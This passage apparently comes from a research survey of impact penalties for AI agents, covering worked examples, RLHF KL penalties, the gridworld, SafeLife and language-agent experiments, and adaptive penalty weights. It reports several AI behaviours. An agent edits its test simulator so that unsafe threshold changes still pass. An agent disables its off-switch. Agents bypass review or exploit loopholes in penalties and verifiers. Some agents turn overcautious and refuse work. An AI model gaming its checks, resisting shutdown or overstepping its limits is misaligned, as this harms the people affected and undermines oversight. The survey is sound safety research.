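These calculations also assume that the penalty can measure the omitted attributes, but designers who could measure them would probably have included them in the objective. A real impact penalty has to protect these attributes indirectly, by discouraging change in general. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to be hard to do robustly when the attributes are numerous and unknown.

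They get their best result by combining the restriction with human supervision. People revise the proxy at regular intervals, and between revisions the agent changes nothing that the current proxy omits. At each step, people name the attribute that adds the most utility per unit of resources and the one that adds the least. The agent gives up some of the second to increase the first, and the process converges on the best possible state. In the feed, it would trade well-being or diversity for revenue or engagement quality until all four were at 5. This requires that people know which attributes to name and that the agent not interfere with their revisions.

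### Three plans

Whether a penalty changes the outcome depends on the plans available to the agent. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when sensor readings cross safety thresholds. The agent can reduce outages by loosening the thresholds, and it can alter the simulator that tests its code so that the tests still pass. These changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

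Suppose the agent has three plans: do nothing, carefully repair the faults that cause the readings, or aggressively loosen the thresholds. The numbers are invented. The last three columns give the proxy value minus λ times the measured impact.

| Plan | Proxy value | True value | Measured impact | Score, λ = 0.2 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
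| Careful | 8 | 7 | 1 | 7.8 | 7 | −2 |
| Aggressive | 10 | −40 | 6 | 8.8 | 4 | −50 |

The careful plan scores higher than the aggressive one if 8 − λ is greater than 10 − 6λ, which means λ must be above 0.4. It scores higher than doing nothing if λ is below 8. Any weight between 0.4 and 8 therefore changes the true outcome from −40 to 7. The penalty lowers the proxy value by 2 points and works without any information about blackouts.

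The example depends heavily on the aggressive plan's measured impact of 6. The measure could understate that impact, because loosening a threshold may mean editing a few lines of code, and the harm may come months later. If the measured impact is only 1.1, the agent chooses the aggressive plan at any weight λ below about 9.1 and does nothing at any λ above it. No weight makes it choose the careful plan. A very high weight still prevents the blackout, but the agent then does no useful work.

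The penalty can select the careful plan at some weight only if that plan has more proxy value per unit of measured impact than the aggressive one. The careful plan's ratio is 8 and the aggressive plan's proxy value is 10, so the aggressive plan's measured impact must be above 10/8, or 1.25. Its actual impact is 6, so the measure can understate it by a factor of almost 4.8 and the penalty will still select the careful plan at the right weight. If the weight is fixed, the measure can understate the impact by a factor of 2 at a weight of 1 and about 4.3 at a weight of 5.

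A penalty based on an accurate impact measure can also fail if the proxy overvalues a plan too much. If the proxy gave the aggressive plan a value of 48 or more instead of 10, no penalty weight would select the careful plan, even with the impact correctly measured at 6.

Goldilocks' Law, a result by Marklund and colleagues on limiting capability, also establishes that a useful penalty weight exists. They penalize an agent for departing from harmless default policies, such as an untrained network. However little information the designers can convey about what they want, some combination of proxy and penalty weight does better than the defaults. The theorem requires that some defaults be better than others, so that even a little information can help the agent choose among them. It doesn't show that the proxy a company has is one of the useful ones, or how to find the right weight.

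### When the penalty selects the harmful plan

In the grid example, a poor measure can at worst fail to help. But Abram Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, pointed out that adding a slightly wrong impact measure to an objective may make the objective worse.

An imperfect penalty can make the outcome worse, as the chemical plant in the first section illustrates. One reaction has a proxy value of 10 and releases three tonnes of harmless oxygen. Another has a proxy value of 9 and releases one tonne of toxic waste. Without a penalty, the controller chooses the first reaction, which happens to be the harmless one. With a penalty of λ per tonne of waste, toxic or not, the scores are 10 − 3λ and 9 − λ, so the controller chooses the toxic reaction for any λ between 0.5 and 9.

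When a penalty changes an agent's choice, the new plan always has lower measured impact than the old one, and its proxy value is the same or lower. The change improves the outcome if lower measured impact is a good enough sign of lower harm, which it was for the grid but not for the plant.

The penalty's net effect depends on how common each kind of case is. If λ is 1, the penalty raises true value by 47 points in the grid case. If the toxic reaction has a true value of −40 and the harmless one 10, the penalty lowers true value by 50 points in the plant case. It then helps on balance only if cases like the grid make up more than about 52% of those in which it changes the choice. If its mistakes only stopped useful work, losing 10 points each time, about 18% would be enough. A measure that ranks harms in the wrong order is therefore a greater concern than one that is merely too cautious.

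One could reply that cases like the grid are more common. Amodei and colleagues argued that a disturbance is more likely to be bad than good, and if so, less disturbance is usually better. But this claim is about typical plans, and a capable agent's search favours plans whose harm the measure misses. Demski calls this the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy, in which designers block one harmful plan and the agent moves to the most similar one they left open.

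However, the penalty doesn't give the agent any new plans. An agent that searches widely enough to find flaws in a penalty would also find flaws in the objective alone, and without the penalty it could also exploit those that lead to large effects. Demski himself thought this kind of backup was worth having if nothing better was available, although he preferred systems that optimize less hard.

Lindner and colleagues suggest another use of the measure that avoids the problem. When a plan's measured impact is high, the agent asks its designers for guidance. If the measure is used only for this, it no longer affects the score, so it cannot move the agent from a good plan to a harmful one. The controller would start with the first reaction and ask about the oxygen, and the operators would approve it. Asking takes up people's time, and it doesn't protect against harmful plans with low measured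 impact.

### Value-independence, safety and usefulness

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2019 that it is hard for an impact measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe, and still let the agent do useful things. He thought researchers were aiming for the first two properties and had not dealt with how this would limit what the agent could usefully do.

This conflict arises, for example, with physical side effects that nobody cares about. Victoria Krakovna, lead author on the relative reachability work, listed heat, air currents and the positions of air molecules among the things likely to dominate an impact measure in the real world. Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, observed that any computer doing important work gives off heat that alters future weather. The computer also changes when people do things, and therefore whom they meet and which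 children they have. Almost every action has an enormous impact if impact is measured as the physical difference from a world without that action.

In the example with three plans, suppose any action adds B to the measured impact, on top of the original 1 or 6. The comparison between the careful and aggressive plans doesn't change, because both rise by the same amount. But the careful plan now beats doing nothing only if λ is below 8/(1 + B). With B at 9, the useful range of λ shrinks from 0.4–8 to 0.4–0.8. With B at 19 or more, it disappears, and the agent either does nothing or chooses the aggressive plan. Lindner and colleagues predict the same choice between inaction and insufficient protection in chaotic environments, and expect it to be worse for capable agents, which can foresee more of the consequences.

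One reply is that an agent that cannot perceive air molecules will not count them, although Krakovna noted that it may need to perceive some things that people cannot, such as a poisonous gas. Another is that a measure based on what an agent can achieve ignores many physical details. Any action leaves the molecules in a room in different places, but only breaking the vases makes it harder to have intact vases. Alexander Turner, the lead author of the work on AUP, gave the example of a single auxiliary goal whose reward is 1 if the agent is still switched on and 0 otherwise. Changes in the air don't affect this reward. Krakovna agreed about this example, but expected goals drawn at random over a detailed description of the world to be mostly about molecules.

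Weather and its consequences are harder to exclude. Krakovna observed that people hold themselves responsible only for effects they could easily have predicted. If a penalty followed the same rule, an AI that could predict much more than people can might deliberately act through the effects that the penalty ignored. Lindner and colleagues proposed comparing the probabilities of outcomes, averaged over all outside disturbances, instead of comparing one course of events with another, an approach they developed from an idea by Armstrong and Levinstein. The measured impact would then be small for a robot that changed next month's weather without making a hurricane more likely, but large for one that deliberately produced a hurricane. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no implementation.

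Filan's deeper concern was that designers would need a description of the world close to the one people use when they judge outcomes. Getting that description might take as much human input as teaching the system what people value, which would make the penalty unnecessary. He called this an impression, not a settled belief. Krakovna replied that an impact measure can depend on human values as long as it is easier to design than a full account of them. She cited a method by Shah and others that infers what people care about from the state they have left the world in, without further human input.

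Krakovna's reply seems best when the penalty is one safeguard among several. Such a penalty does not have to prevent every catastrophe, and its designers can use some information about values to keep it useful. However, the penalty can then repeat their mistakes about values, which a measure that uses no such information cannot do. The fourth premise still needs evidence from systems more realistic than these examples.

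### Rare and extreme errors in the reward

Another formal result concerns a penalty already in wide use. Companies commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward model to people's judgements of answers, then train the chatbot to score well on it while penalizing departures from the original "base" model. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

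$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

where P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the trained model and the base model give answer x. This is a penalty on changes in behaviour, not on changes in the world, but it has the same purpose of limiting the damage from errors in the reward.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that whether the penalty succeeds depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. The paper calls errors heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. In the table below, a model gains about 10 points of average reward by sometimes giving an answer that the reward model greatly overrates. The base model gives an answer overrated by x with probability 1/x² in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−x) in the light-tailed case.

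| Answer overrated by | How often the trained model gives it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

When reward errors are light-tailed, a given gain in reward always requires about the same KL divergence from the base model. When they are heavy-tailed, the divergence required falls towards zero as the model exploits more extreme errors less often. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, some trained models earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence while being no more useful than the base model. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty enough makes the best model under that penalty arbitrarily useful.

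The term "catastrophic Goodhart" suggests more harm than the theorem proves. If a chatbot ends up no better than its base model, its training was wasted, but it hasn't necessarily harmed anyone. However, the theorem gives only an upper limit on usefulness, so the outcome could also be worse. If the overrated answer were very dangerous, a model could give it once in 100,000 responses and incur almost no penalty.

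Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model. The rewards looked light-tailed in most of the tests and ambiguous in one. The researchers then searched directly for overrated text. If 1% of a model's answers were the best example they found, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03 points, at a KL divergence of about 13. This is reassuring about those reward models, although light-tailed rewards only suggest light-tailed errors. The researchers also doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice, and they note that many real-world quantities are heavy-tailed. The theorem also doesn't imply that training will find the bad models, which are only some of the models that score well.

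*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) recommends adding a chi-squared divergence penalty because it limits how far a reward model's accuracy can deteriorate as the trained model departs from the base model. The chi-squared divergence weights large increases in probability much more heavily than KL divergence does. In the heavy-tailed column above, it stays at about 100 in every row, so the penalty is no smaller for rarer, more extreme errors. But if the tail fell as 1/x^1.5, the chi-squared divergence would drop from about 10 in the first row to 0.1 in the last.

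*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that average reward is bounded for a fixed Rényi divergence if the reward has "sub-Weibull" tails. The Rényi divergences are a family closely related to chi-squared. Sub-Weibull tails can be heavier than exponential, but they are lighter than the 1/x² tail in the table. The better penalties therefore work under more extreme errors than KL does, but not under every kind of error.

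A penalty's effect depends on what it measures as well as on its formula. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares penalties on changes in an agent's actions with penalties on changes in the states it visits, which are closer to an impact penalty. In simulations of glucose monitoring and pandemic policy, the penalties on actions produced no improvement over the base policy.

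AUP penalises each action, unlike the KL penalty, which applies to a change in average behaviour. An extreme action therefore receives its full penalty even if the agent rarely takes it, provided that the measure detects the effect. But a large enough error in the reward still outweighs the penalty at any fixed λ, as in the grid example when the proxy value of the aggressive plan reached 48. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. With a cap like Armstrong and Levinstein's, designers can also choose a λ large enough that the penalty on effects above a given measured size outweighs any error in the reward.

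## What impact penalties have achieved in experiments

The examples so far used invented numbers. Experiments can show whether a penalty prevents harm in practice and how much it reduces useful work. But how much we can learn from them about a safety margin depends on the objective the researchers chose.

Most researchers give the agent an incomplete objective, which rewards the right task but omits something the agent could damage along the way. The agent can usually earn about as much reward without doing harm, so even a small penalty can be enough to make it avoid the harm. A wrong objective rewards the harm itself, as in the earlier example of the agent that reduced outages by loosening safety thresholds, so the penalty has to outweigh a real gain in reward. Only experiments with a wrong objective test a safety margin directly, and they are scarce.

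### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in 2019 in five gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares that an agent crosses one step at a time. The agent earned 1 point for completing its task. If it caused a particular side effect, the researchers deducted 2 points from a separate score that the agent never saw. To pass all five tests, an agent had to:

- reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner, where it would be stuck;
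- reach a goal without bumping into a person who was pacing back and forth;
- let an off-switch shut it down, even though it could then no longer reach its goal;
- rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back afterwards;
- reach a goal without blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
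| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, penalty on losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, looking one step ahead | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, looking nine steps ahead | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

The failures match the arguments about baselines in the first section. Both agents with an inaction baseline, including the one that used relative reachability, put the vase back on the belt. The agent with a starting-state baseline blocked the pallet. The agent without a penalty passed these two tests because it had no reason to put the vase back or block the pallet.

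The objective was merely incomplete in four of the worlds. In the off-switch world it was closer to being wrong, because the agent could reach its goal only by disabling the switch, so the reward encouraged something the designers did not want. The full AUP agent gave up the reward and let the shutdown happen.

The version that looked only one step ahead disabled the switch. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step on which the agent is still running, and each later point counts for 0.4% less than the one before, as in the experiment. If the agent disables the switch at once, this goal is worth 250 points. If it does nothing for one step, the goal is still worth 249, because the agent could disable the switch on the next step. The one-step comparison therefore gives an impact of 1, while a comparison with actual shutdown gives 250. The one-step agent left the switch alone only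 when the penalty weight λ was above 1. At those weights it did not reach its main goal in any world, because reaching it ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary goal to zero.

The experiment also supports the assumption that very different goals depend on the same things. In the crate world, five random auxiliary goals were enough to protect the crate, although none was likely to resemble "leave the crate where someone can move it". But each world had only one possible side effect, and the agent that passed every test had a perfect model of what its actions would do.

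### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test the same year. The test is a game built on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for creating patterns in marked squares or for removing red cells. The board also contains green patterns that don't affect the reward, many of them so fragile that a careless agent destroys them in passing. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of a game with where they would have been if the agent had done nothing.

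Wainwright and Eckersley argued that designers should never train an agent on this score. A penalty that singled out green cells would be cheating, because the purpose is to test whether an agent can avoid damage that nobody has listed.

One set of experiments penalized the agent by λ for every cell that differed from its starting state. On boards where nothing moved by itself, a λ of 1 gave a fair compromise between performance and safety, though the agents still did a lot of damage. With larger penalties, they tended to do nothing. On boards with "spawners", which keep producing yellow cells at random, the penalty made agents more destructive towards the yellow cells, because removing them brought the board closer to its starting state. In levels where the agent only had to find the exit, even a mild penalty almost stopped it from getting there and made it no safer.

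Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then applied AUP to SafeLife. A SafeLife board has billions of possible states, too many for the agent to learn about dozens of random goals, so they used one auxiliary goal. They trained a neural network on 100,000 random steps to compress each view of the board into a single number, without choosing what the number represented. The auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The table compares agents trained with this penalty to agents trained by the same algorithm on the reward alone.

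| Task | Reward with AUP | Side effects with AUP, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | higher | 28% |
| Create patterns, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% |
| Create patterns near spawners | 111% of that without a penalty | 39% |

The penalty reduced side effects in all four tasks and lowered the reward in only one. The agents were still learning, and Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide them towards better play. A penalty can't increase the reward of an agent that already earns the maximum.

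They also tested a starting-state penalty like the one in SafeLife 1.0. The agent with this penalty earned less reward than AUP throughout, but it caused fewer side effects on two of the three boards without spawners. The penalty counts every changed cell, which is close to the researchers' measure of side effects, changed green cells, when nothing else on the board moves. Near spawners, the agent wandered and usually earned no reward. How well a penalty does in an experiment therefore depends partly on how closely it happens to match the researchers' measure of harm.

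The AUP results varied between runs and with the experimental setup. In a separate set of runs on the first task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects instead of 28%. Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than using one, which the researchers had not expected and could not explain. By default, λ rose to 0.1 during training. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. The main comparison tested agents on the boards they had trained on. When every game used a new board, side effects increased but remained below those of agents without a penalty.

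SafeLife's objective is incomplete. An agent gains at most a shorter route by destroying a green pattern, so it has little incentive to find gaps in the penalty. The researchers warned developers not to rely blindly on even a well-tested side-effect penalty.

### Agents that do each other favours

More recent work studies language models that act as agents by editing files, sending messages and operating software. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) give two such agents separate programming tasks in the same codebase. One agent, the requester, needs a change to a file that the other owns. The requester is supposed to ask a reviewer, but the reviewer has stopped responding. The owner can make the change without review, which the paper calls a favour.

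In the tasks that tested the penalty, the obvious change breaks a service that belongs to an absent team, while a more careful change does what the requester needs without breaking anything. In one task, a shared function pads product codes to 8 characters, and the requester needs 10. Changing the function affects every team that uses it, but adding an optional setting that defaults to 8 affects no one else.

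The agents earned 10 points for each test that their own work passed. Under the penalty, both also lost 10 points for each test that an absent team's service failed. The researchers stated the penalty in the instructions to the model, GPT-6-Luna, and after each task reported the points lost. They did not retrain the model. Two further conditions had no penalty but gave the agents damage reports. One report listed the failed tests and the edited files responsible, and the other also identified the exact change that caused each failure. Each condition had 200 tasks, and the counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

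| Condition | Favours | Harmful favours | Share of favours that did harm | Requester's tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 155 | 68 | 43.9% | 77.5% |
| Penalty | 141 | 34 | 24.1% | 70.5% |
| Report of failures | 165 | 42 | 25.5% | 83.0% |
| Report with exact cause | 174 | 36 | 20.7% | 83.5% |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, but it also reduced the favour rate from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the requester's success fell by the same amount. The number of harmless favours rose from 87 to 107, so the agents became more careful as well as less helpful. Sometimes they were too careful. In one case, the owner made a safe change without the penalty, but with it only endorsed the proposal and left the work to the absent reviewer.

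However, reports of how many tests had failed reduced harm almost as much without any penalty, and the requester succeeded more often than before. Since the penalty was also accompanied by these reports, some of its effect may have come from them. The experiment didn't test the penalty without the reports, so it can't separate the two effects.

Unlike AUP, this penalty specifies the harm, and it uses the same tests that the researchers used to measure it. By Wainwright and Eckersley's standard this would be cheating, but it shows what a penalty can achieve when its measure is exactly right. Half of the harmful favours still happened, because a penalty can deter an agent only from harm the agent foresees. The agents could not run the absent teams' tests, and the tests they could run still passed after a harmful change.

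When the researchers gave agents a strict rule to make only the changes their own tasks required, favours stopped completely, but the requester no longer completed any of its tasks, a worse result than under the penalty. Keeping a reviewer available worked better than either the rule or the penalty. In a smaller run with the reviewer present throughout, agents did no favours and the requester passed 93% of its tests.

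The researchers tried the penalty on only one model. Other models behaved very differently without a penalty. At most 1.4% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's favours in such tasks were harmful, compared with at least 42.5% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's. The objective was again incomplete, and since every task had a harmless solution, the penalty never had to outweigh the reward for completing the task.

### Training against bad actions

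A developer can also train a model to avoid particular actions. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) introduces a simulated office in which every tool is labeled by its effect. Looking up an event only reads data, moving the event makes a change the agent can undo, and sending an email is irreversible. An agent should ask the user before taking any irreversible action.

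Researchers first trained small models to imitate good examples, which raised one model's success rate from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task and from 52% to 81% on unfamiliar ones. They then trained that model to be less likely to take bad actions, such as repeating a call that creates something or deleting something without asking. None of the three methods they tried did better on unfamiliar tasks than a control that only had more training on good examples.

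These methods lower the probability of specific outputs and don't measure impact, so the result is only indirect evidence about impact penalties. The models also learned from examples, with no reward function for designers to misspecify. Still, as with the damage reports, showing an agent what to do worked at least as well as penalizing it for what it should not do. However, the model partly lost the habit of asking first when it was given tools it had not seen in training, and impact penalties are meant for such unfamiliar situations.

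### What agents give up to avoid harm

In *HarvestBench*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) measured how much language models give up to avoid a side effect when nobody tells them to. Each model drives tractors that bring in corn. When an animal is in the way, the model can drive over it and lose nothing, or go round it, which usually uses 2 units of fuel out of about 200. A model that drives into a rock loses 10 units, and all nine models avoided at least 99% of the rocks.

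The instructions did not cover how to treat animals. When they mentioned only the harvest and teamwork, the six models that reasoned before answering and had comparable data ran over between 85% and 100% of the animals they met. The models could avoid obstacles, and doing so would have taken little extra effort, since no tractor ever ran out of fuel. This is good evidence that an agent may sacrifice what its objective omits for almost no gain.

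The results changed a great deal when one added sentence listed the driver's "morality", without defining it, among the things to be scored. Five of the six models then drove over between 0.4% and 5.4% of the animals, and the sixth drove over 39% of them. In the study's closest equivalent to a penalty, the researchers told two models outright that the treatment of animals counted towards the score. Claude Sonnet 5's rate fell from 19% to 0.6%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 7.5% to 0.4%.

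With the general appeal to morality, restraint depended on how much fuel it took to avoid the animals. Sonnet 5 hit 17% of them when going around took 1 unit of fuel and 39% when it took 8. GPT-5.6 Terra still spared about 95% when going around took the most fuel. A penalty with a fixed weight also restrains an agent less when avoiding harm takes more fuel.

Restraint also depended on unrelated text. Adding four lines about how the tractor works, without mentioning animals, raised Sonnet 5's rate from 3% to 18% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 4% to 39%. Unlike λ, the weight a model gives an instruction can change with the surrounding text. The penalty in the favour experiment was also only an instruction, so its weight could change in the same way.

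### Whether benchmarks notice side effects

These studies all set out to measure side effects, but many benchmarks for language-model agents mainly check whether the agent did the task. Developers also use such checks as rewards in training. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) examined two of these benchmarks. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena consists of office tasks in a web browser. He took correct solutions, added a change nobody had asked for, and recorded whether the automatic check still passed them.

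In AppWorld, Abrich repeated the last action of 48 solutions. In most cases the repetition changed nothing or the benchmark's check rejected it, but in six tasks the check accepted a real duplicate, such as a second payment request to a coworker who owed money for dinner. Adding a line that counted the new requests or songs made the check reject all six. In WorkArena, he filled in an extra field on a form. Of 84 planned comparisons, 36 produced usable results, and the check accepted the unwanted entry in all 36 when it ran once after submission. Running the check after every entry caught many of these changes but still missed text entered last. Neither benchmark's check accepted a run in which Abrich had left the work undone or entered a wrong value that mattered.

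He wrote these changes by hand after reading the benchmarks' code, so the numbers don't measure how often agents make such mistakes. But in 29 of the failed attempts in AppWorld's published runs, the agent sent the same payment request twice. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a 2026 study by Li in which leading agents repeated an action in 56% to 74% of cases where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice.

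Three published training methods use a set of tasks that includes the payment example. These methods would give full reward to an agent that asks a coworker for the money twice, so their objective is incomplete in a way the developers may not have known about. A benchmark built from such tasks would also make an impact penalty look worse than it is, because it would count any useful work the penalty prevented but not any duplicate payments it prevented.

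### Rare and very large harms

SafeLife and the favour experiment are reasonable evidence that a penalty can reduce ordinary side effects by between a quarter and three quarters, sometimes with little or no loss of usefulness. They are weak evidence about harms that are rare and very large. The favour experiment had only 200 tasks in each condition. HarvestBench recorded 7,201 decisions, but if an agent caused a disaster once in 10,000 decisions, a test of that size would still have about an even chance of recording none.

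This matters because rare harms can dominate the total expected harm. In an invented example based on the favour experiment, suppose a broken service does 1 unit of harm, a disaster does 100,000, and a disaster happens once in 10,000 tasks. Without a penalty, the expected harm per task is 0.34 from broken services and 10 from disasters. A penalty that halves the harm from broken services but doesn't affect disasters reduces the total from 10.34 to 10.17, which is less than 2%. If the penalty also halved the chance of a disaster, the total would fall to 5.17, but the experiment would show the same results in both cases.

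Researchers can't solve this by running more tests, since the cases that matter most may be those where an agent has found something its designers overlooked. It would be better to make the harm common by rewarding it, as the off-switch world did on a very small scale. The simulations in *Correlated Proxies* also used misleading rewards, but their penalties did not measure impact on the world. An experiment that gave a capable agent a deliberately wrong objective and a value-agnostic impact penalty would show how large a gain from harm the penalty can outweigh, and whether the agent finds a way round it.

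## How strong the penalty should be

For a given impact measure, the penalty weight λ determines how large a gain in proxy reward from harm the penalty can outweigh. If λ is 2, the agent prefers a plan with 3 more units of measured impact than the alternative only if that plan earns more than 6 extra points of proxy reward. Doubling λ doubles this threshold, so λ is the closest thing an impact penalty has to the size of a safety margin.

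Unlike an engineer's safety factor, λ has meaning only relative to the units of the reward and the impact measure. Turner and colleagues used a default of 0.67 in their gridworlds, and the later SafeLife agents trained with a λ that rose to 0.1, but these numbers don't show which agents had the larger margin. In the gridworlds, the agent stopped finishing its task when λ was above 1. In the crate world, the side effects returned when λ was small. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent becomes effective, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough.

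### Starting strong and relaxing

Alexander Turner had described this procedure in 2018 in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an early account of AUP. His agent has an impact allowance equal to N times the measured impact of a tiny reference action, such as making one paperclip. The penalty for an action is its measured impact divided by the allowance. Since the agent's utility from the task lies between 0 and 1, an action that exceeds the allowance has a penalty above 1, which is more than the agent could gain, and doing nothing is better. A small N therefore corresponds to a large λ. Designers start with a small N, raise it slowly, and stop as soon as the agent is useful, because they don't know which new plans the next increase will make attractive.

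Turner also argued that starting with a small allowance guards against deception. An agent with a large allowance might only pretend to behave well, but the same agent with a small allowance would have to do the best it could within that limit. One reader objected that an agent might do nothing and wait for a larger allowance. Turner replied that the agent rates future plans by its present allowance, so it gains nothing by waiting. The reader suggested instead testing an agent, switching it off, and starting afresh at the next setting, which seems a sensible precaution even if Turner is right.

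The procedure assumes that useful plans become attractive before catastrophic ones do. Turner later proved that this is true under a certain condition. Suppose that proxy values run from 0 to 1 and that doing nothing has no impact. One reasonable plan has a proxy value of 0.7 and a measured impact of 1, and the designers would settle for a value of 0.4. Every catastrophic plan has a measured impact of at least 10.

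- If λ is 0.3 or less, the reasonable plan scores at least 0.4, so the agent chooses a plan with a proxy value of at least 0.4.
- If λ is above 0.1, every catastrophic plan scores less than 0, so the agent prefers to do nothing.

The agent does something useful by the proxy's standard and avoids catastrophe when λ is between 0.1 and 0.3. Designers are certain to stop inside this range if they halve λ at each step, but they might miss it if they divide λ by 10, for example by going from 0.5 to 0.05.

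This result is useful because designers don't need to know how badly the proxy overrates any particular catastrophe, since no plan can have a proxy value above 1. They do need to know that catastrophes have a much higher measured impact than reasonable plans. If the ratio between the two were 3 instead of 10, there would be no guaranteed range. Designers also need a safe place to start, which Turner's paperclip is meant to provide, because the ratio gives the width of the range but not its position.

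A penalty also leaves more room for error than a simple cap on impact. In the earlier example with three plans, the agent chooses the careful plan across a twentyfold range of penalty weights, but only a sixfold range of caps.

Naiff and Goel doubt that designers can count on an agent changing smoothly from safe but useless to effective but harmful as they weaken the penalty. The range where the agent is both safe and useful may be narrow or unstable. It may not exist at all, as in the power grid example when the measure badly understated the harmful plan's impact. Designers may also fail to notice that they have left the range, because the agent can foresee long-term effects of its actions that they cannot. In that case, a good test result is weak evidence that a setting is safe.

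The right penalty weight λ can also change as the agent works. A value that suits a car in a narrow tunnel might make it stop at the junction where the tunnel ends, because each possible turn there affects more of what the car can do next.

### Adjusting the weight after each loss

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proposes Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), a method that adjusts λ while the agent is working. CCO generalizes AUP by replacing the auxiliary goals with "overseers", which can be anything that gives an action a numerical score, including a smaller language model or a simple safety check. This removes the need to calculate how well the agent could pursue each auxiliary goal, which is impractical for a language model.

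At each step, the agent has a list of possible actions a in situation s, with a score U(s, a) for how much it prefers each one. The list always includes a baseline action a₀, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. If qᵢ(s, a) is the score from overseer i, the penalty is

$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \left|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\right|$$

and the agent takes the action with the highest value of U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a). The overseers don't have to agree about what the agent should do. As in AUP, the absolute value means that an action also incurs a penalty if the overseers like it much better than the baseline.

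After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, where 0 means no harm. The designers choose a target α for the average loss and a step size η, and the system updates the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

When α and η are both 0.1, a full loss raises the weight λ by 0.09 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01. λ therefore stays level only if nine harmless steps occur for every full loss, which matches the 10% target.

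The method works because a strong enough penalty always makes the agent take the baseline action. The weight at which this happens is

$$\bar\lambda = \max_{s,\;a \neq a_0} \frac{U(s,a) - U(s,a_0)}{\Delta(s,a)}$$

or zero if no action is worth more to the agent than the baseline. An action worth 6 points more than the baseline, with a penalty Δ of 3, loses its advantage once λ reaches 2. If no other action has a higher ratio, λ̄ is 2. Overman and Bayati assume that the baseline never causes a loss, so there are no losses at all while λ is at or above λ̄.

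This limits how much harm the agent can do in excess of the target. Losses push λ up, but once it reaches λ̄ they stop and it falls again, so it can never rise more than one step beyond λ̄. If λ starts no higher than that, the average loss over the first n steps, written Lₙ, satisfies

$$L_n \le \alpha + \frac{\bar\lambda - \lambda_0 + \eta}{\eta\, n}$$

where λ₀ is the starting weight. In words, the average loss is at most the target plus an allowance that shrinks as the agent takes more steps. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary has chosen.

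If λ̄ is 2, λ₀ is 0, and α and η are both 0.1, the agent can cause at most 21 more full losses than the target permits, however long it runs. Its average loss is therefore guaranteed to be at most 31% after 100 steps, 12.1% after 1,000 and 10.2% after 10,000. The excess losses can actually occur early in the run. For example, if the same harmful action is available at every step, is worth 2 points more than the baseline and has a penalty Δ of 1, the agent takes it 23 times in a row before λ is high enough to stop it.

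Starting with a strong penalty, as Turner proposed, almost removes this allowance. With λ₀ at 2, the agent can cause at most one loss more than the target permits. The drawback is a slow start, since λ falls by only 0.01 per harmless step and would take about 140 steps to drop from 2 to 0.6.

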